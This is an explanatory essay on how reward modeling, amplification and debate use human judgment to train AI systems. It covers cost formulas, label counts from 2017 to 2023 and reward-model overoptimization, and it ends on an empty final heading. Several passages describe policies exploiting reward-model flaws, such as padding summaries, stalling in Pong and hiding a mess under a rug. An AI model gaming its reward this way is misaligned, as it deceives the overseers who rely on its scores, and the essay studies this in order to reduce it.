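# The Cost of Human Judgment in Training Aligned AI: Reward Modeling, Amplification and Debate

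## How reward modeling, amplification and debate use human judgment

Reward modeling, amplification and debate are three methods for training AI systems on people's judgments of how good a model's outputs are. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described all three in papers from 2018, and developers have since used reward modeling to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. The inventors worried early on that collecting human judgments would take too much time and money, and much later research has tried to reduce how many are needed.

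Reward modeling, amplification and debate are attempts at alignment. Paul Christiano, who previously ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, defined an aligned AI in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align AI systems built with today's machine learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs do better on some measure. Nobody writes the model's behavior by hand, so that behavior depends heavily on where the measure comes from.

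### Why a formula will not do

The rules of a board game determine whether a program won or lost, but no one knows how to write a rule that measures whether an assistant is helpful and honest. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed "helpful, honest, and harmless" as a working definition of an aligned assistant, and acknowledged that all three criteria are at least somewhat subjective. What counts as harmful varies between people and cultures, and with who is asking. They thought honesty was the most objective of the three, and expected that some parts of honesty training could work without human input.

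People have tried using formulas instead of human judgment. ROUGE, a long-standing formula for scoring summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured how often ROUGE and human labelers picked the same summary out of two. They agreed about 57% of the time on summaries from an ordinary model, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from a better model trained with human feedback.

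The model learns from people's judgments of its outputs, which works as long as people are able to judge them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. For example, a program can score a game, and a person can say whether a car is being driven well. The paper places designing a transit system "beyond human scale", because no single person can take in enough of the problem to judge a proposed answer, and waiting years to see how the system performs is far too slow for training. Amplification and debate are attempts to train models on such tasks, whereas reward modeling is meant for tasks that people can judge unaided.

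### Who judges what, and when

Take a model that has to summarize a 400-page government report in one page. Three terms are needed to describe its training.

The *policy* is the model in training, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, formally defines it as a mapping from everything that has happened so far to a probability distribution over the next action. For the summarizer, what has happened so far is the report plus the words already written, and the next action is the next word. The *reward* is a number used in training to rate how good an output was, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. A *label* is one recorded human judgment, most often a choice between two outputs, such as that summary B is better than summary A.

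In reward modeling, people compare outputs during training. The policy writes two summaries of the same report and a labeler picks the better one, which is repeated thousands of times with different reports. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these labels to predict which summary a person would prefer. It then scores new summaries in place of people, and the policy is trained to get higher scores. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Labelers may compare more summaries in later rounds, since an improved policy makes new kinds of mistakes, but they never have to score every attempt. The policy runs without them once training ends.

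Reward modeling relies on the assumption, stated openly by Leike and colleagues, that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of short Reddit posts, where a labeler can read the post and both summaries in one sitting. Longer texts take far more reading. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers read whole books, which took more than 12 hours on average, while writing the summary took a little over one hour more. Someone who only judges a summary saves that last hour but still has to read the book. For long documents, then, judging takes nearly as long as doing the work, unless the judge has help.

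During training, amplification gives a person copies of the current model as assistants. Asked for a summary of the report, the person splits the job into smaller questions, such as what chapter 4 concludes or whether the cost estimates changed between drafts. The copies answer these, and the person combines the answers into a summary. The model is then trained to produce the combined result directly, in one step. This is a form of *distillation*, which means teaching one model to reproduce quickly what a slower process would output. At first the model's answers are useless and the person does everything. As the model improves, the person shifts to coordinating, and the team can take on harder questions than before. Christiano and colleagues also proposed a "human predictor", a model that imitates how the person splits questions and joins answers, so that the person has to do it only some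 of the time. In their own experiments, on five toy problems such as finding the distance between two points in a network, a hand-written algorithm replaced the person.

In debate, a person judges an argument between two models. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets this up as a zero-sum game. Both models see the question and each gives an answer, in this case a summary of the report. They then take turns making short statements, and at the end the judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. One model might object that its opponent's summary leaves out a doubling of the budget on page 212, and the opponent might reply with a footnote showing that the ministry withdrew that figure. The judge reads two passages instead of 400 pages. Because only one model can win, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on the claim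 that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and only experiments can settle whether that holds for real questions and real judges. The judging again happens during training, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei expected a reward model to replace the human judge in most debates. A trained model can give its opening answer without a debate or a judge.

The methods overlap. Leike and colleagues proposed a recursive version of reward modeling, in which a model trained on an easier task helps people evaluate a model on a harder one, and they counted this as a form of amplification. Wu and colleagues' book-summarizing project fits both descriptions. Their model summarized short sections, then summarized those summaries, and so on up to the whole book, while labelers judged each summary only against the text it summarized. A single step took a labeler less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read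 and summarize a book.

### What an aligned system might cost

*Oversight labor* is the human time spent judging, comparing, correcting or specifying an AI system's behavior in order to train it. It includes the time of paid labelers and of the researchers who write their instructions and check their work. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeler hours for their training data, and what they called significant researcher time to keep the quality high. They trained each labeler, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring whether labelers agreed with the researchers.

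The labor of human oversight is part of the *alignment tax*, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) uses the term for what people give up by insisting on aligned systems. In the worst case described in the *alignment tax* entry on the forum LessWrong, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, Christiano distinguishes two responses. Companies and governments can resolve to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

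The 2018 proposals tried to reduce the disadvantage of building aligned AI. Leike and colleagues wanted aligned agents to have no drawback in cost or performance, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones. Irving and colleagues wanted safe methods to be competitive with unsafe ones. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records the same priority and contrasts it with the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who were more willing to settle for a safe AI with very narrow abilities. If competitiveness is the goal, a method that needs expensive human judgment is flawed, even if the judgments are good.

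Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, later divided the alignment tax into three in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. They are a performance tax, which is ability lost through alignment, a development tax, which is the effort and expense of doing it, and a time-to-deployment tax, which is the delay before release. This division is useful for a company deciding whether to align a product, but less useful for finding the cost of human judgment, because the development tax combines labelers' pay, researchers' time and computing bills. For that purpose, it helps to separate human time, computing power and lost performance, and to treat delay as something that any of them can cause.

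Human time was already scarce in the project that made RLHF standard. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They employed about 40 contractors. Because of the cost, most comparisons had only one labeler. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a second label would clearly have been useful.

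Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took little computing power compared with training GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues measured computing power in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The two main stages of turning it into the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 and 60, together less than 2% as much. Leike's "pretty rough" guess for the full development cost of InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's. If both figures are about right, most of the money went on something other than the final training runs. That money would have covered labelers, engineers, researchers and failed experiments, but Leike's guess does not include a breakdown.

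Lost performance is the cost that researchers have measured most often, and recent papers sometimes mean nothing else by "alignment tax". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training, and θ_safe is the model after it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts how complicated a technique is to implement. Neither measure includes labelers' hours, so a method found to have "almost no alignment tax" may still have required a lot of human work.

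Studies differ on whether aligning a model makes it worse at other tasks. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original kind of training back in. Askell and colleagues tried a method that took much less work than RLHF, a 4,600-word prompt of sample conversations that two of them had written ad hoc. It made small models worse at other tasks but had little effect on large ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that large models trained with RLHF did better than plain language models on virtually all capability tests, so the alignment tax was negative.

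The alignment tax, a loss of general ability from alignment training, has persisted. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained models directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that the loss depended on which labels they used. Average general ability fell by 0.08 points when the original model had almost no preference between the paired answers. When it had a stronger preference, the loss reached 0.84 points in one group, for the same gain in agreement with human preferences. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that studies of the tax measure different things. It recommends testing safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other, which seems right given such mixed results.

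Performance, computing power and human time can also be traded for one another. Leike suggests expressing lost performance as extra computing power, so an aligned model that has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart has a 100% tax. Amplification uses more computing power to save expert time. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, it took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on known answers, but it did not need an expert who knew the answers. A reward model also substitutes computation for human time each time it scores a summary that a person would otherwise have had to read.

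The costs also arise at different times. Users bear the loss from a weaker model every time they use it, whereas oversight labor goes into training and costs the same whether the summarizer handles ten reports or ten million. Leike adds that most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the size of the model, which would make human judgment a shrinking share of the total as models grow. But larger models also take on harder work, which takes longer to judge and needs judges who know more. It is therefore unclear whether human time was ever the largest of the three costs, or would remain so if it was. It is also unclear whether the proposals for reducing it worked, since a method can save labelers' hours and still leave people with more difficult work elsewhere.

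## The original worry and how to calculate the cost

Paul Christiano was worried about the cost of human judgment before he helped write the amplification and debate papers. He explained why in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital. The essay dates from January 2016 at the latest, because Arbital's *Reward engineering* (2016) links to it. According to *Reward engineering*, developers can consult the objective they really care about, a person's opinion of the output, but it is "just too expensive to frequently evaluate".

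### Why old labels go out of date

Much of machine learning avoids this problem. To train a program that recognizes cats in photographs, people label a collection of photographs once, and any number of later programs can learn from the same collection.

Christiano gives the example of a harder case, a system that answers questions. People could write a database of questions and answers, which later systems could reuse. But a system trained to match those answers gets no credit for a good answer that differs from the human one. It also has to answer as a person would, even where it should do something else. For example, it never learns to admit that it doesn't know some common-sense fact, because the people who wrote the database all knew it. Real users also ask things that the database doesn't cover, such as follow-up questions about the system's strange mistakes.

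Alternatively, people can score the answers that the system actually gives. This avoids all of those problems, but a different system will give different answers, and so will the same system after more training. Developers therefore need on-policy labels, meaning labels on the outputs of the current policy, and they have to keep buying new ones. The same problem arises when a system acts in a complex environment, because a new policy gets into situations that the old one never reached.

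Agents can learn the wrong behavior when the labels are old, as an experiment from the following year shows. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games using comparisons between short video clips. In one test, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, and a program with access to the true score made them in place of a human. The agents did poorly. In Pong, a tennis-like game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered, and the researchers added no new labels to correct it.

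Christiano wrote in *Efficient feedback* that the cost of feedback "may be a long-term obstacle" to methods that rely on a lot of it. He thought it was already slowing research. For instance, he knew of no one using human judgments to train models to explain their own decisions. People would need to judge a huge variety of explanations, and the right kind of explanation might depend on the model giving it, so labels for one model might be little use for another.

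Arbital lists three remedies. One is a learned evaluator, now called a reward model, which keeps learning alongside the main system. Another is active learning, which asks people only about the cases likely to teach the system most. The third is semi-supervised learning, which combines a few human judgments with a lot of other data. Active and semi-supervised learning were already standard research topics, but researchers usually assumed that all labeled data was scarce, whereas Christiano expected developers to have plenty of ordinary labeled data and too few on-policy labels.

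### A limited oversight budget

A few months later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, including Christiano, 2016) gave the problem its current name, *scalable oversight*. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's reward would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. No user has time to do that after every training attempt, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

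These easy-to-check signals make the shortage of human time a safety problem as well as a financial one. A robot trained to leave no visible dirt can hide a mess under the rug, which a thorough inspection would reveal. Amodei and colleagues therefore asked how to combine a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones to get the most from a "limited oversight budget". The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result of a full inspection, and later that what it finds when it looks for dirt usually predicts that answer. Their main framework for this was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of its attempts.

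They also suggested two ways to avoid asking people to judge every action. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and leaves the details to sub-agents, whose rewards it sets, so people have to judge only the broad decisions. In distant supervision, people give general hints or statistics about how the system's decisions should look overall.

By 2018 the amount of feedback was the first of five challenges that Leike and colleagues listed for reward modeling. The other four are:

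- keeping the reward model accurate in situations unlike its training data
- stopping the agent from exploiting loopholes in the reward
- preventing outcomes so harmful that they must not happen even once during training
- making sure that the agent really learns what a correct reward model rewards.

Given unlimited labels of the right kind, a large enough reward model could memorize the correct reward for everything. In practice, whether the labels a developer can afford are enough depends on how well the reward model generalizes from them. Leike and colleagues saw some reason for optimism, because an agent that already understands cooperation, fairness or what other people believe might need much less feedback than one learning these ideas from scratch. But models can also generalize in ways that no person would, and the researchers doubted that a large number of labels would be enough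 to fix that.

Solving the other challenges can also require more labels. Collecting feedback throughout training lets people correct loopholes as the agent finds them, but Leike and colleagues warned that this could be "prohibitively expensive" unless the agent helped to decide when to ask. They also considered adversarial training, which here means searching for cases that fool the reward model and giving them to people to review. They wrote that even if this worked, it might need more data than anyone could afford.

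### Why competition makes the cost more important

Christiano was concerned that training methods differ in how much human involvement they need, because he thought more involvement was usually better for keeping AI under control. If involvement makes training slow and expensive, developers with competitors have a reason to choose methods that need less of it. Researchers have since used competitiveness as a test for new proposals. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assessed amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, among others, on "training competitiveness" as well as on whether they would produce an aligned system.

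Suppose one human judgment costs 1,000 times as much as producing one output. If people judge every output, training costs about 1,000 times as much as it would for a competitor with a free automatic signal. If they judge one output in 1,000, it costs twice as much, and if they judge one in 100,000, it costs 1% more. An expensive judge is therefore affordable if the system can learn from very few judgments.

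Competition sometimes favors human feedback. RLHF can make models more capable, and a developer will pay for labels that improve a product. But this incentive mostly applies to qualities that customers notice. Someone using the report summarizer will notice clumsy prose right away, but may never learn that the summary omitted a doubling of the budget on page 212. So competition probably puts the most pressure on developers to cut slow, careful judging, which is also the kind most likely to catch serious errors.

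### The cost formula

The cost of paying people to judge outputs is a product of five factors:

$$C = N \times h \times w \times k \times R$$

Here N is the number of judgments per round, h is the hours per judgment, w is the hourly wage, k is the number of raters who judge each item, and R is the number of rounds. A round means collecting labels on the current policy's outputs and then training on them.

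The figures in the table below are illustrative and don't come from any real project. They assume one rater per item.

| What people judge | Judgments per round | Time each | Hourly wage | Rounds | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 1,000,000 | 2 minutes | $30 | 1 | 33,333 | $1 million |
| Comparisons for a reward model | 50,000 | 2 minutes | $30 | 1 | 1,667 | $50,000 |
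| The same, repeated as the policy changes | 50,000 | 2 minutes | $30 | 5 | 8,333 | $250,000 |
| Comparisons by an expert | 50,000 | 4 hours | $100 | 1 | 200,000 | $20 million |
| The same, repeated as the policy changes | 50,000 | 4 hours | $100 | 5 | 1,000,000 | $100 million |

A two-minute judgment at $30 an hour costs $1, so judging a million outputs costs $1 million. A reward model trained on 50,000 comparisons reduces this to $50,000, or to $250,000 if the developer collects new labels five times. Longer training increases the saving, because the reward model can score ten million outputs for the same labeling cost, as long as it stays accurate.

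Expert judgments in the example cost $400 each instead of $1, mostly because each takes four hours instead of two minutes. The extra time multiplies the cost by 120, and the higher wage multiplies it by a little over three. The original $50,000 would buy 125 expert comparisons, so the reward model would have to learn as much from those as it previously did from 50,000.

Using more raters per item is also expensive for what it achieves. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. A majority vote of three raters is then right about 90% of the time, at three times the cost.

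The 2017 Atari experiments provide real figures to check against. Christiano and colleagues also worried that direct human feedback was far too expensive for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. They estimated that they needed to reduce the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude, and with a reward model they reduced it about a thousandfold. Their clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds per question on average. About 5,000 labels took roughly five hours, which came to about $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one training run cost about $25. They concluded that there was already little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

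By 2017, the original worry had mostly gone away for video games. But people could make those judgments in seconds without any expertise, while a 400-page report takes much longer to judge and requires expertise.

Leike and colleagues also estimated the cost of annotating films, which might teach a model about human intentions. All the films over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database totaled about 500,000 hours. At ten hours of work per hour of film and $10 per hour of work, annotating them would cost about $50 million. That is more than the cost of a round of expert comparisons in the table, but developers could reuse the annotations because they wouldn't depend on any particular policy.

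### Which factor each remedy reduces

All three of Christiano's remedies reduce N, the number of judgments. With a learned evaluator, N no longer has to grow with the number of outputs. Active learning uses the remaining judgments where they help most, and semi-supervised learning adds information from unjudged data. Researchers are still working on reducing N. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that RLHF can learn dramatically more from the same amount of data with an algorithm that keeps updating both the reward model and the language model as new human choices arrive.

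Reducing N doesn't shorten a judgment that takes four hours. Amplification, recursive reward modeling and model-written critiques try to reduce h by giving the judge help, and debate tries to reduce it by pointing the judge to the few passages that matter. These methods might also reduce w, if a model's help lets a cheaper non-expert do an expert's job. AI feedback replaces the wage with the much lower cost of running a model, although people still have to write the model's instructions and check that it follows them. With automatic checking, people build a program, which then judges each output.

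The number of rounds, R, depends on how quickly labels go out of date. A reward model that generalizes well needs replacing less often. R may also depend on what raters are asked. Christiano pointed out that if people give absolute scores, the scores have to be adjusted as the system improves, because an answer that once deserved a top score may later be mediocre. Comparisons avoid this, since raters only say which of two answers is better.

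Lowering one factor in the cost can raise another. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that the reward model learned more from each comparison when the clips were longer. They therefore needed fewer comparisons, but each one took longer. Very short clips didn't save much time, because people needed a moment to work out what was happening. They settled on the shortest clips for which judging time was still roughly proportional to length.

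Despite these improvements, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still lists the cost and operational complexity of collecting preference data as one of its two main challenges.

### Waiting time and the ability to judge

The formula counts the hours people work but not how long the developer waits for them. In the example, 1,667 hours of comparisons would take 40 labelers about a week. The 200,000 hours of expert work would take 100 experts about a year if they worked on it full time, or about two and a half years if each spent 15 hours a week on it alongside another job. Five rounds would take five times as long, because the labels for each round depend on the policy the previous round produced. Hiring more people shortens the wait only if enough qualified people exist.

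Ziegler, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected labels on GPT-2's outputs while training it. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, *Fine-tuning GPT-2*, an outside company typically had to return labels within about 30 minutes of the model producing a sample. Checking label quality at that speed was difficult, and the team often discovered only after training had finished that quality had dropped. The software also became much more complex, and a bug in any part could break the whole system. OpenAI recommended alternating between collecting a large batch of labels and training on it. This gives people more time to check each batch, but the policy then trains for longer on labels that are going out of date.

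The formula also assigns a cost to a judgment regardless of its quality. Amodei and colleagues were mainly concerned with cases where a person could evaluate the result properly, given enough time. Researchers have since used "scalable oversight" more broadly. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) divides the problem into the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behavior at all.

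Paying for more time or a second opinion can fix some bad judgments, such as the simple mistakes people make when they are rushed or distracted. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that on hard examples people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and extra time. If all the raters find the same wrong answer convincing, a majority vote will confirm it. Leike and colleagues listed outcomes that an unaided person can't judge, including low-level machine code, the design of a corporate network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. The gene's effects may take years to appear, so even an expert who spends far more than four hours on the question may have no reliable evidence to judge by.

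## Learned reward models as a replacement for constant labeling

Reward models were meant to reduce the number of human judgments, but between 2017 and 2023 the number of comparisons researchers collected for one project rose from a few thousand to more than a million. The number grew partly because developers used reward models for much broader tasks, and partly because a reward model becomes unreliable as the policy it trains changes.

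### RLHF step by step

RLHF for a language model usually begins with imitation. Labelers write good answers to some prompts, and the model learns to produce similar text. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The resulting model is the starting point for reinforcement learning.

The policy then generates several outputs for the same prompt, such as summaries A and B of the 400-page report. The outputs differ because word choice is partly random.

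Next, a labeler says which output is better. Reading the report takes most of the labeler's time, so it makes sense to show more than two summaries at once. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four outputs, and Ouyang and colleagues asked them to rank between four and nine. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so ranking nine gives 36. But these comparisons overlap, since each output appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed them into the training data as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted, fitting its training examples closely but doing worse on new ones. They solved the problem by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

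The developer then fits the reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, so that it outputs a single score instead of a next word. To connect scores to choices, researchers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two summaries, and P(A ≻ B) is the predicted probability that a person prefers A. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%, and if A is three points ahead, it is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which estimates each player's chance of winning from the gap between their ratings.

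Training the reward model means reducing its average loss over all the labels:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.31, and if the labeler chose B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen outputs and lowers those of rejected ones. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. This let Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero.

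The formula implies that people almost never pick the wrong output when one is far better, but labelers sometimes click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a labeler answered at random.

Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to get high scores from the reward model. The reward also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

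$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, x is the report, y is the summary, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes that summary, and π₀(y | x) is that probability for the starting model. β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the starting model to write a summary, the logarithm is 4.6. With β at 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, the summary loses 0.46 points. The average of this logarithm over everything the policy writes is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

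Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent, because they asked labelers to judge only style.

### How many outputs one label covers

In the 2017 Atari experiments, agents trained for 50 million time steps. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons for each game, or about one for every 9,000 steps. Each comparison showed a labeler two 25-step clips, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour. This was closer to the intended use of reward models than a game with a known score, because no one had a formula for a good backflip.

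In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote 2 million outputs during training. It learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style with 5,000 labels, or one for every 400 outputs, and 10,000 or 20,000 labels gave similar results. Summarization was harder, and the researchers collected up to 60,000 labels for it, or one for every 33 outputs.

Labels can also be useful beyond the task and the people they came from. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. The largest version agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the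 groups they were trained on. This suggests that a small team's labels can substitute for those of other labelers, at least ones the developer hires in the same way.

Training on the reward model's scores takes a lot of computing power. Reinforcement learning for Stiennon and colleagues' largest model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 specialized chips for a day.

### Why the number of labels kept rising

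Projects used more labels over time, even though each label covers hundreds of outputs. The largest published count in this series comes from *Llama 2* (2023), which describes how Meta trained an openly available language model and a chatbot based on it.

| Project | Year | Task | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 comparisons |
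| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | One Atari game | 5,500 comparisons |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Continuing stories in a given style | 5,000 choices among four |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Summarization | 60,000 choices among four |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Following general instructions | Rankings for 33,207 prompts |
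| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Helpful and safe conversation | 1,418,091 comparisons |

The trend is clear enough, although the counts are not strictly comparable. The InstructGPT rankings, for example, contain somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many outputs labelers ranked each time.

The most obvious cause is broader tasks. A label from 2017 helped teach one game, while InstructGPT's labels had to cover writing stories, answering questions, brainstorming, rewriting text and chatting. Meta's labelers judged conversations that averaged about four turns. Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two goals can conflict, and gave labelers different instructions for each.

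Extra labels also have diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons are about 22 times their 65,000, or about four and a half doublings. If the same trend held, that increase would add about five points.

A more recent result describes how slowly the policy itself improves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters, so that they could afford up to 300,000 labels. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The largest improvement they could get grew roughly as

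$$\sqrt{\log M}$$

where M is the number of comparisons. If improvement were exactly proportional to this, going from 5,000 comparisons to 1.4 million would increase it by only 29%. In some of their tests plain log M fitted about as well, so the square root is uncertain. But improvement in proportion to M, or even to the square root of M, fitted far worse. They have not yet tested the rule on labels from people.

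Reward models made each human judgment more valuable, which gave developers a reason to buy more of them, even when the improvement was slow. Meta's reward models were still becoming more accurate after more than a million comparisons, which the company took as a sign that more labels would help. Ouyang and colleagues had a stronger argument. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT's final training runs had also been cheap compared with GPT-3's. They concluded that, for their customers, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

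Meta moved labelers from writing answers to judging them after finding that the model's own answers were often as good as the ones people wrote. It stopped collecting written answers at 27,540 and suggested putting more of the effort into comparisons. A model that writes as well as its labelers can still learn from their choices, although *Llama 2* reports that pairs of answers became harder to tell apart in later batches. Meta's final helpfulness reward model agreed with labelers on 81% of the pairs where they had called one answer "significantly better", but on only 55% of those where they saw almost no difference.

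### Overoptimization

Even with a million labels, a reward model makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit during training. A common mistake is favoring longer text. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked which version the reward model scored higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the largest reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. A policy can therefore raise its score by writing overly long summaries.

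Overoptimization means training a policy so hard against a reward model that the score rises while true quality falls. To study this, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker drift penalties and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved at first but got worse with more optimization, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

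Measuring reward model overoptimization precisely would take a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

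They used two kinds of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that the gold score R followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

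α describes how quickly true quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement fades. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty.) Both numbers depend on the proxy. A larger proxy has a lower β for both kinds of optimization, so it remains useful for longer.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, true quality under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, with an improvement of 1.25. Reaching that peak requires picking the best of about 1,400 outputs. Picking the best of 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried, gives d = 3.2 and an improvement of only 1.16, so the developer generates more than 40 times as many outputs for a slightly worse result.

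Gao and colleagues connect the two numbers to two kinds of error. One is noise. The summary with the highest score among thousands is probably good, but noise has probably also inflated its score. Noise slows improvement but would not by itself make quality fall. The fall comes mostly from the other kind, errors on outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer summaries were better in all the training examples, the model may give high scores to absurdly long ones too.

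More labels help with both problems. The proxies in these experiments were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved beyond that. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it.

Gao and colleagues found that the drift penalty stopped the policy from moving too far from the starting model, but at any given distance, the policy was no better than one trained without the penalty. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can help a developer avoid the falling part of the curve, but it can't raise the peak.

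Developers can also train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested several such methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality, and found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted them well. The problem seems to come from optimizing hard against a limited set of labels, with or without a reward model.

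### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

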